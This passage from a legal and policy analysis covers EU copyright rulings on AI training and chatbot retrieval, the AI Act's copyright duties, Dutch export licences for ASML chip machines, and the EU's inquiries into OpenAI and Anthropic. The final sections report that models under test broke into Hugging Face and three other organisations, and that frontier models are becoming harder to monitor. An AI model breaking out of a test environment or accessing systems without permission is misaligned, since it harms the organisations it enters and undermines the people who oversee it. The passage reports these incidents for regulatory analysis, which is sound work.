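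Advocate General Szpunar discussed training anyway, at length, for completeness. He warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

Part of this discussion concerns whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU. At the hearing in March 2026, the judges asked whether Google's training abroad escaped European copyright rules, according to *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges* (Preiss, 2026). If the Court follows Szpunar's advice on admissibility, its judgment will probably leave that issue open, and developers will not know for certain whether European courts could apply EU copyright law to a training run in the United States.

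In Szpunar's view, using protected works for training involves reproduction. He treats the finished model separately from the data preparation and training. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that training as such is not reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix anyone's protected expression. Their argument is more persuasive for the finished model than for the steps before it, because a developer that saves an article to a disk has copied it, whatever the model later retains.

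Szpunar thinks the text and data mining exception generally covers this copying, so the copying does not usually make training unlawful. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he holds developers to the exception's two conditions. They may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs, including those made through robots.txt or Google-Extended, a setting that lets websites keep their pages out of Google's AI training. A reservation in a website's terms of use may also be enough, if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

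The main objection to this reading is based on the three-step test, an international rule that limits every copyright exception. An exception must apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. Owners can argue that AI training fails the test because they already sell training licences, which few companies will buy if the law lets them train for free. Szpunar accepts that this market exists and that free training would reduce its revenue. But he considers that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs, and concludes that the test does not require a narrower reading of the exception.

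If the Court adopts this view, an American company would gain less by moving its training out of the EU than by moving it out of Britain. The company would no longer have to respect opt-outs, which is valuable if many large publishers use them, but it could lawfully train on everything else on the open web without leaving the EU.

### Like Company v Google: chatbots that retrieve the news

Szpunar wanted the Court to focus on Gemini's answers. A model's training data doesn't cover later events, so many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks about the news, the system searches the web, fetches relevant pages and gives their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. This can involve copying an article long after training, even if the article was never in the training data.

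Where a model was trained does not matter for this kind of copying. Szpunar considers retrieval an online use of a press publication and finds that the EU can regulate it here without breaching the principle of territoriality. An American developer that wants to offer news answers in Europe has to take the publishers' right into account, even if it trains all its models in American data centres.

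The right is narrow, though. It protects the way an article expresses the news and leaves the facts free for anyone to repeat. In Szpunar's view, a chatbot's use of an article can infringe the right of reproduction in two situations:

- The chatbot gained access unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or a technical block on scraping.
- The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

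A provider also makes an article available to the public, which is a separate infringement, if the article's expression systematically shows up to this extent when users ask about it. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly agree to this use, but he thought Google appeared to have appropriate measures in place.

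Like Company's own example shows how hard it can be to meet this standard. In July 2023, one of its websites reported that a Hungarian singer, Kozsó, wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user later asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described a special pool measuring 25 by 15 metres and mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that none of these details were in the article. Szpunar thought the answer probably did not infringe the publisher's right. The invented details do not copy the article's expression, though they may mislead readers.

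Companies can comply with these rules without changing the underlying model. KIberblick suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages and comparing answers with the original articles. Szpunar does not specify which measures would be enough, however. A company could limit these changes to users in Europe.

Szpunar believes his approach leaves publishers in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel disputes this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), which counts 34 points at which the opinion relies on a claim about the market, 18 of them without a source. As Szpunar notes, Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become less visible in search results. Schrepel's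 most important objection is that the publisher therefore risks losing most of its readers, while Google can usually find the same story on another site.

This objection seems right for routine news, although a newspaper with exclusive reporting has more to withhold. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training, but this is only a partial fix because, according to KIberblick, the signal does not cover retrieval. Competition law may therefore help publishers more than copyright does. Schrepel points out that the Commission opened an investigation into the same conduct by Google eleven months before the opinion.

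### GEMA v OpenAI: song lyrics inside a model

On 11 November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment, the Regional Court of Munich I found that a model can contain copies of protected works. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. The court largely ruled in GEMA's favour.

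The court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a reproducible form because short, ordinary prompts reliably produced them, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The lyrics are not stored in the weights as readable text, but EU law defines reproduction very broadly, as copying "by any means and in any form", whether direct or indirect. The court held that this kind of memorisation is a reproduction, and that the chatbot's output of the lyrics also infringed copyright.

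Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI could not rely on the text and data mining exception either. The exception lets a developer make the copies it needs to analyse works. A lyric that stays in the finished model is no longer needed for analysis, and it can replace the original for someone who wants to read it. This part of the judgment is compatible with Szpunar's view that training is generally lawful, because a court could accept that OpenAI was entitled to analyse the songs and still object that the model had kept them.

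The results in London and Munich also conflict less than they appear to. The English judge found that the model in her case stored none of Getty's photographs, while the German judges had evidence that a model had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs nearly intact. Models tend to memorise material that occurs many times in their training data, and the lyrics of famous songs appear on many websites. The two courts might still have disagreed on the same evidence, but neither held that every model is a copy of everything it was trained on.

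If a court finds that a model contains copies, copyright owners can use that finding wherever someone stores the weights, but the Munich order shows the limits of this. The court told OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and it did not order OpenAI to delete the models from servers in the United States. The court also upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), though it dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people.

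OpenAI could therefore comply with the order on storage by serving German users from another country. It would still have to stop ChatGPT from giving the lyrics to people in Germany, and a filter can do that. An open-weight developer would find this harder, because it could not add a filter to copies that people in Germany had already downloaded. The judgment gives both kinds of developer a reason to remove duplicates from their training data and to test how much their models have memorised. European privacy regulators have given them the same reason.

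OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells still listed the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court of Munich in September 2026. The lower court's judges had expected the Court of Justice to clarify the law in Like Company, the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. If the Court declines to answer the training questions there, GEMA v OpenAI may settle them, since a German court could refer its own questions about memorisation. It would be a better case for doing so because the lyrics themselves are evidence of what OpenAI used. GEMA has said, in connection with a separate case against the music generator Suno, that it wants licence fees for training as well as for output.

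### The AI Act's copyright duties

In the AI Act, EU legislators tried to deal with training abroad by attaching duties to the sale of the model. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. The AI Office can enforce both duties with fines.

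Recital 106, in the Act's introductory explanations, says that a provider should comply with the duty to have a copyright policy no matter where the copying for its training took place, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. On this reading, a developer that trains a model in Virginia and sells it in Paris has to respect a French newspaper's opt-out during training.

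João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, objects that a recital cannot create a duty that the articles of a law do not contain. Recitals help courts interpret the articles, but they are not binding. Article 53(1)(c) only requires companies to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Since that law does not normally apply to copying in the United States, a company that copies only there might comply without changing anything. Achieving the recital's aim would require extending EU copyright law to acts abroad, which conflicts with the territorial nature of copyright.

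A reasonable reply is that respecting opt-outs can be a condition of sale, like the rules on imported food and medicines, without European copyright law applying abroad. Article 53(1)(c) specifically mentions opt-outs, and a duty to respect them would achieve very little if it covered only the small share of large models trained in Europe. The objection is still serious, because the legislators left the rule about location out of the article. Until a court decides, the AI Office can press for the broad reading, and providers have a respectable argument against it.

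Even on the broad reading, the duty does not make training in the United States an infringement of European copyright. A French newspaper that finds its articles in a model can complain to the AI Office, but the AI Act does not give it a claim for damages over copying in Virginia. The Act could improve how developers treat opt-outs in future models, but it would not compensate rightsholders whose work was already used.

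The public summary is supposed to help copyright owners enforce their rights. Szpunar referred to the duty to publish it when he considered how publishers could check whether a developer had respected their opt-outs. But the summary may be too general for that, because the Commission's template asks large developers to list only the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. A small news site like Like Company's could easily be missing. Kochetkov describes the summary as the only routine source of information for owners, who cannot inspect a training dataset, and argues that it suits regulators better than the owners who would act on it. He reviewed forty laws, rulings and policy documents, mostly from the EU and the United States, and found none that creates a general duty to credit authors whose works are used in training.

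A more detailed summary would have helped Like Company to show whether Google had trained on its articles. It would not have been enough for Getty's training claim, because the summary covers what a developer used and Getty needed to know where the copying took place. Other owners who want to sue under national copyright law may also need to know where the servers were.

### Rules in other countries

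Some countries have made it matter less where a model is trained by allowing more training on copyrighted works. Since 2019, Japan has allowed anyone to copy works for data analysis, including for profit, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works and the copying does not unreasonably harm the copyright owners. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 contains a similar exception for people with lawful access to the works, and contracts cannot override it. Neither country gives copyright owners a general opt-out like the EU's.

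In December 2025, a committee appointed by India's government proposed letting developers train on any work they had accessed lawfully, with no right for copyright owners to refuse. Developers who earned money from their models would pay royalties through a central body. Owners would largely avoid having to prove which works a company had copied, because they would not need to win a lawsuit to be paid.

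British copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. It has since rejected that approach in favour of licensing, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions. British licensing organisations are developing a collective licence for AI training, through which developers would pay authors and publishers. A developer that trains abroad may have little legal reason to buy that licence unless Getty wins its appeal.

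## Chips: Dutch export licences for ASML machines

Export controls affect an AI developer through its suppliers, rather than through its data and users as privacy and copyright law do. The Netherlands is in an unusually strong position because the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Since 2023, the Dutch government has required export licences for a growing range of chip-making equipment. It has used them to restrict exports to China, largely at American urging, and has never used them to impose safety conditions on an AI developer.

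### From the machine to the data centre

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and covers it with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, and the factory uses the pattern to remove or add material. The factory repeats these steps for dozens of layers until the wafer carries billions of transistors and the wires between them.

Light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer patterns. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) or longer, while its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Nikon in Japan also makes DUV machines, but only ASML makes EUV machines, as Gore-Langton (2026) notes in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*.

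ASML sells its EUV machines to a handful of chipmakers. The most important for AI is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the processors that Nvidia and Google design. Cloud companies install servers containing these processors in data centres, where developers train their models. A Dutch export licence therefore applies at the start of the supply chain for nearly every leading model, several sales away from the developer.

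A factory without EUV machines can make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with a DUV machine, a method called multiple patterning. This takes more steps, and each pattern has to line up with the previous one to within a nanometre or two, so costs rise and more chips are defective. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses this method to make AI chips for Huawei.

### EU law and national control lists

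The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (European Union, 2021), covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. A company needs a licence to export anything listed in the regulation's Annex I from the EU. The Commission updates Annex I to reflect what member states have agreed in international export control groups. The main group for chip equipment, the Wassenaar Arrangement, makes decisions by consensus and includes Russia, so adding new items can take a long time.

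Article 9 lets a member state control further items on its own, but only for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or human rights. The state must notify the Commission and explain its reasons. Under Article 10, another member state must then require a licence for the same items if it has told the exporter that they may be used in ways that threaten public security or human rights.

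The member state where the exporter is established decides on individual licences, which normally last up to two years. The exporter must name the end user and usually states what the goods are for. Under Article 15, the authorities must consider everything relevant, including international commitments, foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk that the goods will end up with someone else. They can suspend or revoke a licence.

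These rules apply to other countries as well as China. A general EU authorisation covers most exports to the United States, Japan and a few other allies, but not to Taiwan or South Korea, so ASML also needs Dutch permission to supply TSMC in Taiwan.

### The Dutch measures since 2023

The Netherlands restricted EUV machines first (as recounted in the trade publication Computable), and ASML has never sold one to China. The first national measure on other machines, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), took effect on 1 September 2023. It covers the more precise DUV machines, some equipment that deposits thin layers, and the membranes that protect EUV masks from dust.

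The measure uses two numbers to decide which DUV machines need a licence. The first is the smallest feature the machine can print, which must be 45 nanometres or less:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. In ASML's immersion machines, a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises it to 1.35, which gives a resolution of about 36 nanometres. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 gives about 52 nanometres and needs no licence. The second number is the overlay, which measures how accurately the machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed. The 2023 measure applies to machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, which are the most useful for multiple patterning.

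ASML applies to Dutch customs for a licence and names the final destination and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of end use. The government decides case by case and can attach conditions. It can revoke a licence if the exporter gave false information or broke a condition, or if foreign or security policy requires it. The trade minister justified the measure by saying that advanced chips can contribute to weapons. The minister expected about 20 applications a year after an initial 24.

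The government then extended the list twice. The September 2024 *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2024) added immersion machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometres, which brought in two older ASML models, the 1970i and the 1980i. ASML had previously needed American licences for some exports of these models, so the change moved those licensing decisions from the American government to the Dutch one. A January 2025 amendment (Staatscourant), in force from April, added measuring and inspection equipment, software for designing masks, and more deposition and cleaning tools. It also covers upgrades that let a controlled DUV machine process at least 1% more wafers per hour, which gives the Dutch government some control over upgrades to machines that Chinese factories already own.

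In November 2025 the EU added the most precise DUV machines to its Annex I, so every member state must now require a licence to export them. The Netherlands removed them from its own list through the *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (Staatscourant, 2025). The older immersion machines and most of the equipment added in April stayed on the Dutch list.

The Commission published a compilation of national lists in July 2026, which allows other member states to use the Dutch entries under Article 10. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) reports that the compilation also includes a Finnish list covering GPUs and TPUs, Google's AI chips. Finland has thus applied the same article to chips that AI developers use directly, rather than to the machines used to make them, although it exports few such chips.

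Japan began requiring similar export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment in July 2023. Without this requirement, Chinese factories might have bought some DUV machines from Nikon instead of ASML.

### The dispute with Washington in 2026

The Dutch and American governments agree on keeping EUV machines out of China, but they disagree about how much further export restrictions should go and who should decide. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and AI. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration in Washington the same week the Netherlands was lobbying there against a bill to curb ASML's exports, according to Gore-Langton's *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026).

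The bill, called the MATCH Act, would make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan tighten their controls on China or face American restrictions on their companies' equipment. It would probably cover both sales and servicing of immersion DUV machines, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg. Servicing matters because these machines need spare parts and regular maintenance to keep working.

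The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risks for ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill might prevent ASML from doing any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). If the bill passes, the government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it.

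### Effects on ASML and on China's computing power

ASML's sales figures are poor evidence of how well the licences work. According to its annual reports, China's share of sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, after the first measure had taken effect. Chinese factories were buying the machines they could still get, and ASML was filling older orders. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company expects China to account for about 20% of sales in 2026. This fall does not necessarily come from stricter licensing, because AI has also increased demand for ASML's machines elsewhere.

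The better evidence is that China cannot yet make chips with an EUV machine of its own. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen that could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. In June 2026, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that one of the company's EUV machines might be operating in China, which ASML denied.

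ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would make Chinese competitors develop faster. He has a commercial interest, but the argument is plausible for DUV machines, which Chinese factories can still buy from ASML. It is weaker for EUV machines, since the existing ban already gives China a strong reason to build its own.

China's shortage of AI chips is visible in its data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to compare Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger is one of the largest in China but has only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which would put Colossus 2 at well over a million. An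 H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, so it does not account for other differences between chips, such as memory. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

The shortage limits Chinese companies. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek in training one of its models.

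Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to American export controls and do not measure the Dutch contribution separately. American controls probably matter more than Dutch ones at present, because the United States decides how many Nvidia chips China can buy. If it allowed exports of three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

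Huawei's own production depends first on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI processors, which American rules also restrict. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects this ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times, because Huawei can only use manufacturing processes of the 5 to 7 nanometre class.

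The lack of EUV machines is one of the main reasons China is stuck at that level, so the Dutch contribution is likely to grow as memory becomes less of a bottleneck. It is still hard to separate entirely from the American contribution, because Chinese factories also lack American etching and deposition equipment, and because the Netherlands restricted EUV exports under American pressure.

### Could a licence carry safety conditions?

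The Dutch government could in theory use the same licences to influence the leading American developers. For example, it might let ASML deliver EUV machines to TSMC only if TSMC agreed not to make AI chips for companies that refuse independent safety tests. The Dual-Use Regulation neither mentions nor rules out such a condition.

EUV machines are already in Annex I, so the government would not need a new public security reason to require a licence. It would have to justify the condition, but Article 15 gives it wide discretion to consider security and end use. The EU's Court of Justice has also read "public security" broadly in export cases. In *Werner* and *Leifer* (both 1995), it held that the term covers external as well as internal security, and that a serious disturbance of foreign relations can be enough. A condition meant to stop models from helping people make biological weapons would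 fit this reading much better than one about copyright or biased answers.

The main legal difficulty is that the machine is only indirectly connected to the AI model. The government would have to show that the condition was proportionate even though the machine also prints chips for phones and cars and the AI developer is not a party to the sale. The notes to the 2023 measure describe conditions mainly as a way to ensure that equipment reaches its stated destination and is used as stated. A court might accept a promise from TSMC about its customers as a condition on end use, but requirements for how those customers train their models would be much harder to justify on that basis.

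Enforcement would also be indirect. The United States claims control over some foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology, but the Dual-Use Regulation has no equivalent rule. The Netherlands could not fine a developer in California or stop TSMC from shipping chips to it. It could only refuse TSMC further machines, parts or software.

The practical objections are stronger than the legal ones. ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so the American government could cut off a vital component if it disliked Dutch conditions on American companies. The Netherlands would therefore need at least tacit American consent, and if the United States wanted such conditions, it could impose them on its developers directly.

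China could retaliate if the conditions affected its companies. According to SemiAnalysis, Lutnick has said that the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to get China to restart shipments of essential materials. The Netherlands would have less to bargain with than the United States. In April 2026 China restricted exports of dual-use goods to several European organisations over military ties to Taiwan, according to a ministry statement reported by GMTEight.

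Refusing a licence would also slow the growth of computing power only after some years, so it would not stop a dangerous training run this month. A new EUV machine can take a year or more to go from order to full production, and the chips must then be packaged and installed before anyone can train on them. TSMC already owns many EUV machines as well. Withholding spare parts would work faster, but it would also disrupt the supply of chips for almost everything else.

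Taiwan is better placed than the Netherlands to impose conditions on AI chips, because TSMC makes them there and sells them directly to the companies that design them. Since June 2025, Taiwanese companies have needed a licence to export controlled goods to Huawei and SMIC. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, so it is even less likely than the Netherlands to use its licences against American developers.

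## Internal testing: the EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Foreign law generally has little influence on how developers test their models, and export licences have none. The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating testing from abroad. In 2026 the European Commission used the Act to question OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. By 6 December the Commission had not found that either company had violated the Act, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered the tests.

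### Which models and companies the AI Act covers

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. An AI agent, which plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser, is a system built around a model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define an agent. The heaviest duties on systems apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and an agent that a company is only testing will rarely count as high-risk. The Commission's influence over such an agent therefore comes mainly from the rules for the model inside it.

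As a rough test, Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text, speech, images or video. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 left the Act's reach over providers outside the EU unchanged. These providers must also appoint a representative in the EU before they enter the market, which gives the Commission a contact there.

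Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month:

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

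A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify a model trained with less computing power as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach justify it.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips long before a large training run, so they usually know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. The Commission describes the duty as applying when providers know they are developing such a model, so a company may have to report a model before it is finished.

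These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period matters little for the leading developers because they replace their models several times a year.

### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give this documentation to the AI Office on request, and supply information to companies that build products on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-weight developers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk.

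For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

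Under the Act, a break-in by a model under test counts as a serious incident only if it causes harm such as a death, serious damage to property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights law. A company could reasonably argue that entering a server and reading some files does not cause such harm.

The duties in Article 55 are very general, so independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs and follows it has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The safety chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Commission's statement on the start of enforcement lists the same four (Fortune, 2026). Signatories decide in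 advance how much risk they will accept, test each model against those limits and send the AI Office a report when they release it. They also promise a first report within five days if a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Such a breach is closer to what happened in 2026 than anything in the Act's definition.

The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance another way. The Commission has said that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

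### From a question to a fine

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a company discuss the company's safety practices. It held such talks during the first year, when it had no power to compel anyone. It has had that power since 2 August 2026 and can use it if talks are not enough.

Article 91 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can ask the Commission to make such a request.

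Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can do this if the company's answers are not enough to determine whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The company must give access through an API or other technical means, which can include source code. Unlike a document request, an evaluation lets officials check a company's claims about its model directly.

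Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also restrict sales of the model in the EU, or require the provider to withdraw or recall it. A provider can avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. EU competition authorities settle many cases in a similar way.

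These measures work less well before release. The Commission cannot withdraw a model from the European market if the company has not put it there, and Article 93 does not expressly allow it to stop a training run or a test. It would have to present such an order as a measure to reduce systemic risk. An American developer could challenge the order in the EU's courts while continuing its work in California.

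The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for four kinds of violation: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a measure under Article 93, and denying access to a model for an evaluation. A company can therefore be fined as much for a false answer about a test as for the failure the answer conceals. Christoph gives the same percentage and amount for most violations, but only 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model. That lower tier does not appear in the text of the law. Christoph estimates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

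To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Before deciding, it must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before the enforcement powers began, sets out the detailed procedure.

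### The break-ins and the requests for information

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model under test had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI called its case an unprecedented security incident, and experts saw it as an example of the loss of control over advanced AI that they had long warned about.

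The Commission's new powers took effect within days of these disclosures, although the Act had set the date in 2024. More than 30 companies received the first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and writes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler had found the AI Office very cooperative until then, but the requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documentation ready. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 101 makes no exception for simple requests.

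Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen described the first requests to the Scientific Panel on 9 October. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that they covered three topics:

- security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of;
- evaluation by outside experts;
- monitoring of how people use the models.

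On the same day, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter an investigation, though the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. The Commission wanted more detail on the break-ins and asked whether they had affected any organisations in the EU.

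In November the EU asked the companies more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), drawing on the news site Rapporteur, reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The EU also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

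The question about the number of incidents is probably the most useful. The public knows about the July break-ins because the companies disclosed them, and the Scientific Panel has told Virkkunen that many similar incidents may go unreported. An American company can decline to answer a journalist, but it risks a fine if it gives the Commission an incomplete list, even if a court later finds that the tests were outside the Act.

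Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Opening an investigation would not mean either company had broken the law.

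### Is an escaped model on the market?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a model is on the market or a system is in service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent is in service because it has escaped from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, quotes an unnamed Commission official who agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said that it could once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

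Scannell's argument is stronger here. The Act defines placing on the market as supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in. Article 2 makes the rules for models depend on supply on the market. Unlike many laws, they do not apply wherever harm occurs, so it is not enough that some of Hugging Face's affected customers were in the EU. The comparison with a virus gives a good reason to regulate dangerous tests, but it does not show that an escaped model has been placed on the market.

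The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could also argue that it does not apply when a model under test gets into a working computer network. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. This definition fits a planned trial, such as one of recruitment software with real applicants, much better than an accident during a security test.

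Article 2(1)(c) may also be relevant, because it covers providers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. But it concerns systems, and it would be odd to say that a hacked organisation had "used" the output of the agent that attacked it.

### The exemption for scientific research

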